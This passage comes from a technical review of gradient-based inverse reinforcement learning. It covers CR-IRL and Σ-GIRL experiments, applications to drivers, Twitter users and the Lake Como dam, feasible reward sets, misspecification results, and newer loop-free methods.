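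The second task was one-dimensional linear-quadratic control, with 20 expert trajectories. The expert's action was K times the state plus Gaussian noise, with an optimal K of about −0.615, and the true reward penalised the squares of the state and the action. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli ran GIRL twice, using those squares as features and then absolute values. When the noise variance was 0.01, the agent trained on CR-IRL's reward approached the expert's K faster and more closely than agents trained on either GIRL reward or on the true reward.

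Metelli's plots of the rewards show that GIRL with the squared features recovered the true reward almost exactly, even though its agent learned more slowly than CR-IRL's. With a variance of 1, CR-IRL's agent settled on a K well away from the optimum, although this hardly changed its average return.

In Car on the Hill, a car has to reach the top of a slope without going too fast or sliding too far back. The expert took a random action 10% of the time, and CR-IRL received 20 trajectories. The new agent learned with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates Q from recorded transitions and does not use policy gradients. It again learned faster from the recovered reward than from the original, and ended up performing better than the clone. The true reward is +1 for reaching the top safely, −1 for failing and 0 elsewhere. The recovered reward looked so different that Metelli said it seemed uninformative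 at first glance.

### Why a recovered reward can teach faster than the true one

Phase two probably explains much of this. In Taxi, the true reward for a good turn arrives only with the delivery, many steps later, so the learner has to work out which earlier actions earned it. An advantage gives that information immediately. If the expert is optimal, its true advantage is never positive, and taking the action with the highest immediate advantage in each state is already optimal. Metelli notes that an agent learning from advantages can therefore use a smaller discount factor.

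That cannot be the full explanation, because in linear-quadratic control CR-IRL's reward also beat the true advantage function. Phase three selects for steepness, and at a variance of 0.01 Metelli estimated a second derivative of about −28,700 for CR-IRL's reward, compared with −223 for the advantage function and −6 for the true reward. The second derivative scales with the reward, so these figures exaggerate the difference if the rewards are on different scales. But training used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so bigger rewards alone would not explain the faster learning.

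CR-IRL defines its reward only on state-action pairs that the expert visited, so the experimenters had to fill in the rest. In Taxi, they gave every unvisited pair the lowest reward found among the visited ones. In linear-quadratic control, they averaged the rewards of nearby visited pairs, then gave equal weight to that average and a measure of how close the pair was to the demonstrations. Learning was slow and erratic without this bonus for staying near the expert, so part of the speed also came from a term the experimenters added by hand.

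None of these causes requires the reward to be the expert's own. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that the rewards that fit the expert assign different values to other policies, and that the demonstrations carry no information about which values are right. A learner starts with a poor policy and passes through many others before reaching a good one, so its speed depends on how the reward ranks those policies. Fast learning is therefore evidence about that ranking, which the expert's behaviour does not determine.

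### Away from the demonstrations

The gaps in the reward matter most when the environment changes. If a bridge closes, the detour may consist of roads the expert never took, and CR-IRL has either no reward or a penalty for those roads. The advantage also depends on the old road map, because V(s) includes the expected total reward for the rest of the trip with the bridge open.

The reviewer who questioned the cloning comparison was mainly concerned that features rich enough to bring any policy's gradient to zero may fit the recordings at the expense of generalisation, and asked what the method offered beyond behavioural cloning. Metelli largely concedes the point in his thesis. He did not test transfer, and CR-IRL does not seem to enforce it, since the reward draws the agent back towards the expert's behaviour. He expects better transfer from experts who explore widely, because fewer pairs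 would then carry a penalty. Hwang and colleagues, who extended the method to sub-tasks, offer some encouraging evidence, reporting that their recovered rewards sped up learning on related tasks.

A method that fits the expert's policy also fits the expert's mistakes. In Taxi, Metelli found that the number of trajectories affected CR-IRL's results only when the expert was noisy. His explanation is that more trajectories from a noisy expert contain more bad actions, and the recovered reward does not penalise actions the expert took. Collecting more data therefore does not correct for an imperfect expert.

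*On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2020) expands the 10-page conference paper into a 34-page journal article. Like the conference paper, it uses the gradient to generate the space of rewards and the Hessian to select one. It covers both finite and continuous tasks, and its main result is still that agents learn faster from the recovered reward than from the true one.

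## Repairs, field data and the limits of inference, 2017 to 2026

### Allowing for noise in the Jacobian

Sampling errors can give the estimated Jacobian full rank, so that no reward fits exactly. GIRL then chooses the reward that gives the smallest gradient, treating every entry of the matrix as equally reliable. In 2020, Ramponi and colleagues introduced Σ-GIRL, which accounts for the uncertainty of each entry.

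Each entry of the estimated Jacobian D̂ is an average over n trajectories, so by the central limit theorem its error is roughly Gaussian when n is large. Σ-GIRL models D̂ as a Gaussian centred on the true Jacobian, with covariance Σ/n. It then searches for weights ω and a corrected Jacobian M that satisfy Mω = 0 and maximise the likelihood of the observed D̂. Changing an uncertain entry lowers the likelihood only slightly, so the correction changes those entries most.

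For any given weights, a formula supplies the best M, which leaves a search over the weights alone:

minimise (D̂ω)ᵀ C(ω)⁻¹ (D̂ω)

Here C(ω) is proportional to the covariance of D̂ω. In effect, Σ-GIRL measures the size of the gradient relative to its own sampling error.

Suppose a policy has two parameters. For the first, the estimated gradients of two features are −0.5 and 1.5, which cancel with weights of (0.75, 0.25). For the second, they are −1 and 1, which cancel with weights of (0.5, 0.5). GIRL returns (0.625, 0.375), halfway between these weights. If the errors in the estimates are independent and the second parameter's are ten times as large, Σ-GIRL returns about (0.75, 0.25).

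Σ-GIRL reduces to GIRL when, for each policy parameter, the gradient error is the same for every feature, and these errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated across parameters. The errors are unlikely to be identical across features, though they are often correlated because the gradients come from the same trajectories.

The change also helps when the expert is imperfect, because the reward GIRL recovers then depends on the units of the features. In Σ-GIRL, a change of units rescales a feature's gradient and its sampling error by the same factor, so the recovered reward stays the same. But the optimization problem is generally no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum.

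For d policy parameters and q features, Ramponi and colleagues proved that the expected error in the weights satisfies

E‖ω̂ − ωᴱ‖ ≤ (4/s) √(dq‖Σ‖/n)

Here s is the smallest non-zero singular value of the true Jacobian, which is small when the feature gradients nearly line up. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. It assumes that Σ is known, that the true weights are unique and that the Jacobian estimate is right on average, though an error in the cloned policy can bias that estimate.

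In a two-dimensional control task with four equally weighted features, Σ-GIRL recovered better weights than GIRL and relative entropy IRL. Ramponi and colleagues made the expert's actions much noisier in one dimension than in the other so that the benefit would be easy to see. In a continuous gridworld with three features, Σ-GIRL came very close to the expert's weights with only 30 trajectories. GIRL also did well, while relative entropy IRL and CSI did much worse. The expert's weights in the gridworld were in the ratio 1 : 100 : 0, so the method mostly had to find the one feature that mattered. The control task is the harder test of whether it can recover a trade-off, because all four features mattered equally.

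### Grouping experts by intention

Σ-GIRL can also group experts by what they want, because it assigns a probability to the data under each reward. The user chooses the number of groups. The algorithm starts with random rewards, calculates the probability that each expert belongs to each group, re-estimates each group's reward from its likely members, and repeats the last two steps. Tateo, Pirotta and colleagues had already extended GIRL to several experts in *Gradient-based minimization for multi-expert inverse reinforcement learning* (2017).

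Ramponi and colleagues tested the grouping in a gridworld with puddles. One agent walked straight through the puddles to the goal. The others avoided them, some by first going up and some by first going down. Σ-GIRL grouped the puddle-avoiders together despite their different routes. It also recovered the right weights from the combined data of two of these agents, but not from one agent's data alone. This is probably because two different policies that are optimal for the same reward give two sets of equations for its weights.

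With five demonstrations per agent, the calculation took 1.25 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for an earlier method that solves the forward problem. With 100 demonstrations, the times were 1.5 and 93 seconds.

### Drivers, Twitter users and a dam operator

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, applied Σ-GIRL to three sets of human decisions.

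In the first study, ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway, each for 50 stretches of 40 seconds. The model covered only the decision to change lanes. Its three reward features were penalties for staying out of a free right-hand lane, for changing lanes, and for being close to the vehicle in front. The last also stood for speed, because the simulator slowed the car when it got too close. Likmeta and colleagues divided the drivers into four groups:

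| Drivers in group | Free right lane | Lane changes | Distance to vehicle in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The group of three kept right and overtook slow vehicles, which Likmeta and colleagues considered the best driving. The group of five cared mainly about speed and rarely used the right lane.

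Likmeta and colleagues could not calculate the error in the recovered weights because nobody knows the drivers' true weights. Instead, they trained a new agent on each group's recovered reward and compared its score under that reward with the drivers' scores. For three of the groups, the trained agent generally scored best, the group's own drivers came close, and the other drivers did badly. For the group of five, the trained agent scored worst, which they attributed to the training procedure. Even if every group had followed the first pattern, the test would only show that the drivers do well under the recovered reward, and they might do equally well under many others.

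Lane changes were rare, so the researchers repeated them in the data used for behavioural cloning. This probably made the fitted policies change lanes more often than the drivers did, which is a problem because the gradient formula depends on the policies' action probabilities.

The second study, which Ramponi and colleagues had first reported in 2020, examined why 14 Twitter accounts retweeted some posts and not others. The data included 468,304 tweets from late 2018 and early 2019. The features were a tweet's popularity, the number of recent retweets and the time since the last one. One of the algorithm's three groups had a weight of 0.78 on popularity, and its four members were mostly commercial accounts, including a bot and a company. The algorithm was not given the account types, so this is some evidence that the grouping reflects a real difference. But the researchers could not observe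 which tweets a user had seen, so they assumed that a user saw each tweet from a followed account with a probability of 1%. The record of what users declined to retweet is therefore partly simulated.

The third study used daily records, from 1946 to 2010, of the dam that regulates Lake Como in northern Italy. Its operator has to balance limiting floods on the shore, meeting the water demand of farms downstream, and avoiding drought. Over the whole period, Σ-GIRL gave flood control a weight of 0.47, water demand 0.34 and drought 0.19.

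The operator's priorities may have changed in 65 years, so Likmeta and colleagues also looked for the dates that best divide the record into periods with different rewards. This requires solving an IRL problem for every possible interval of years, about 2,100 in all, which would take a lot of computation if each required repeatedly solving the forward problem. When they divided the record into five periods, water demand had the largest weight from 1960 to 1988, at 0.47. The weight on flood control rose to 0.94 for 1989 to 2002, after a record flood in 1987. From 2003 to 2010, which included severe droughts, drought had a weight of 0.59 and water demand 0.41.

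The history makes these results plausible but is not an independent check, since Likmeta and colleagues chose five periods partly because that division was the easiest to interpret. They could not explain why the flood-control period began in 1989 rather than 1988. They also report that badly designed features usually push all the weight onto one of them. Without a known reward for comparison, the weights alone cannot show whether the 0.94 for flood control and the 1.00 for one of the drivers reflect a strong preference or a poor set of features.

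In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that each change in a learning agent's policy parameters follows the policy gradient, and infer the agent's reward from those changes. Because the gradient is not zero while the agent is learning, its direction distinguishes a reward from its negative, which a zero gradient cannot do. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies learning agents, which use noisy gradient descent with random restarts.

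### From one reward to a graded set

Several rewards can explain an expert's policy even when that policy is known exactly, so better statistics cannot remove this ambiguity. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. Ng and Russell had described this set in 2000 for a known policy and transition model. Metelli and colleagues studied how much data is needed to estimate it when both are unknown. Estimating the whole set separates the evidence in the demonstrations from the assumptions added by a selection rule, such as CR-IRL's preference for the sharpest peak.

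The estimate is feasible in small environments. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues published an algorithm whose sample requirement grows at most with the square of the number of states. In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli use a simple example to show why large environments are different.

In a one-step task with two actions, action 1 might earn a reward of w in every state and action 2 a reward of 0. If the expert always takes action 1, every w from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes action 2 in a single state, only w = 0 is feasible. An algorithm that has not seen the expert in that state cannot determine which set is correct, so it has to observe every state. On the Pittsburgh road map of Ziebart and colleagues, that would mean watching a driver on more than 300,000 road segments. The feasible set can also contain infinitely many rewards, which no program can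 list.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* introduced a graded alternative in 2024, which Lazzati and colleagues extended in 2025 to imperfect experts and to fixed datasets. They score a reward r by how much return the expert gives up under it:

loss(r) = J*(r) − Jᴱ(r)

J* is the best possible return and Jᴱ is the expert's. A loss of zero means r is in the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both assign 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, but the first assigns 0.99 to the muffin and the second assigns 0. Neither is feasible, because the cake scores higher than the muffin under both. Their losses are 0.01 and 1, however, and the first is clearly a better account of the choice.

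In the two-action task, a single exceptional state among 1,000 equally likely ones adds at most 0.001 to the loss, so missing that state has little effect on it. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm takes one reward at a time and checks whether its loss is below a threshold. If the rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the number of samples the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of states.

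A small gradient is a much weaker test than a small loss, because it compares the expert only with slightly different policies, while the loss compares the expert with every possible policy. The gradient's size also depends on how the policy is parameterised. In the three-action example used to explain CR-IRL, the gradient is zero under the reward that CR-IRL selected, but the loss is 0.82 because always taking the middle action would earn that much more than the expert does. The opposite reward, which CR-IRL ruled out because it makes the expert the worst in its class, has a loss of only 0.41. Which reward fits better therefore depends on whether the expert could have chosen a policy outside the class, which the recorded actions do not show.

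Under this loss, the zero reward still gets a perfect score, and dividing any reward by 100 divides its loss by 100, so comparisons are meaningful only between rewards on a common scale. Calculating J* also requires solving the forward problem for each reward, and the algorithm has to explore the environment to learn its dynamics. The version for fixed datasets covers only environments with finitely many states. GIRL avoids these requirements by making only a local comparison.

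### When the assumptions about the expert are wrong

The feasible set and the graded loss both depend on an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward. If the goal is imitation, a wrong assumption may do little harm as long as the resulting policy works, but it matters much more if the goal is to find out what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model will fully capture how people's preferences lead to their actions. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount the future by a constant factor and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural research suggests otherwise.

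A slightly wrong model of the expert can lead IRL to a reward far from the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They proved that if the assumed discount factor differs from the expert's at all, IRL cannot guarantee a reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds for optimal experts and for the standard models of noisy ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

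Reward shaping explains the result. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.99 but the analyst assumes 0.98. In the analyst's model, adding 0.98χ(s′) − χ(s) to the reward changes nothing, because the terms cancel along a trajectory. At 0.99 they do not quite cancel, and each arrival in a state s adds −0.01χ(s). If χ is zero everywhere except one state, each visit to that state carries a penalty of 10 when χ is 1,000 there and a bonus of 10 when it is −1,000. The two rewards are equivalent in the analyst's model, although one drives the agent away from the state and the other attracts it. With a large enough χ, they are almost at opposite ends of the scale, so at least one must be about 0.5 or more from the truth.

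This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the allowed rewards may avoid it. GIRL restricts them through its short list of features. A small change in the discount factor changes the Jacobian only slightly, and if the solution is unique, the weights also change only slightly. But this protection requires features that can express what the person cares about, which was doubtful in the field studies. Likmeta and colleagues also assumed the time horizon at Lake Como. They treated each year as a separate trajectory, which meant assuming that the operator planned no more than a year ahead.

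### Newer ways around the loop

Research on avoiding repeated forward problems has continued, mostly with other methods. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a diffusion policy to the demonstrations. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections, and in training it learns which small changes would make an action more typical of the expert. If the expert follows the maximum entropy model, those changes point in the direction that increases Q(s, a). Chen and colleagues therefore fit a Q function to these directions and then calculate a reward from it.

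Like CR-IRL, their method recovers values first and then the reward, without training a policy in between. But it uses the gradient with respect to the action rather than the policy parameters. It also treats the actions an expert takes more often as more valuable, whereas GIRL with a flexible policy would treat the expert as indifferent between actions.

The new method has its own ambiguity, because adding any function of the state to Q leaves Q's slope with respect to the action unchanged. The addition changes the reward by a form of shaping, and a separate stage has to choose the function. Chen and colleagues report that the method trained two to three times as fast as the fastest competing methods on four benchmarks, including a simulated kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen, and that its rewards were as good or better. Their discussion of related work omits GIRL and CR-IRL, which also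 infer a reward without the loop.

Other recent methods reduce the computation the loop requires. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two levels of optimisation but approximate the computationally intensive second-derivative term in the reward update. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) presents an algorithm that updates reward and policy in a single loop and proves that it converges for neural-network rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) returns to Ng and Russell's approach, which needs no loop when the transition matrices are known.

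The name GIRL can cause confusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) uses an algorithm also called Gradient Inverse Reinforcement Learning, but that algorithm computes an optimal policy for each candidate reward, which Pirotta and Restelli designed their method to avoid.

If the goal is only to imitate, an algorithm can skip the search for a reward. Successor feature matching adjusts a policy directly until its expected feature totals match the expert's. Pirotta's later work also concentrates on imitation. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model already trained, on data without rewards, to act well under many different rewards in one environment. This training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, before anyone has seen the expert. Given a few demonstrations, the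 method then finds a matching policy within seconds, without further reinforcement learning. Some versions infer a reward along the way, but only to choose the policy, so any reward that leads to the right behaviour is sufficient.
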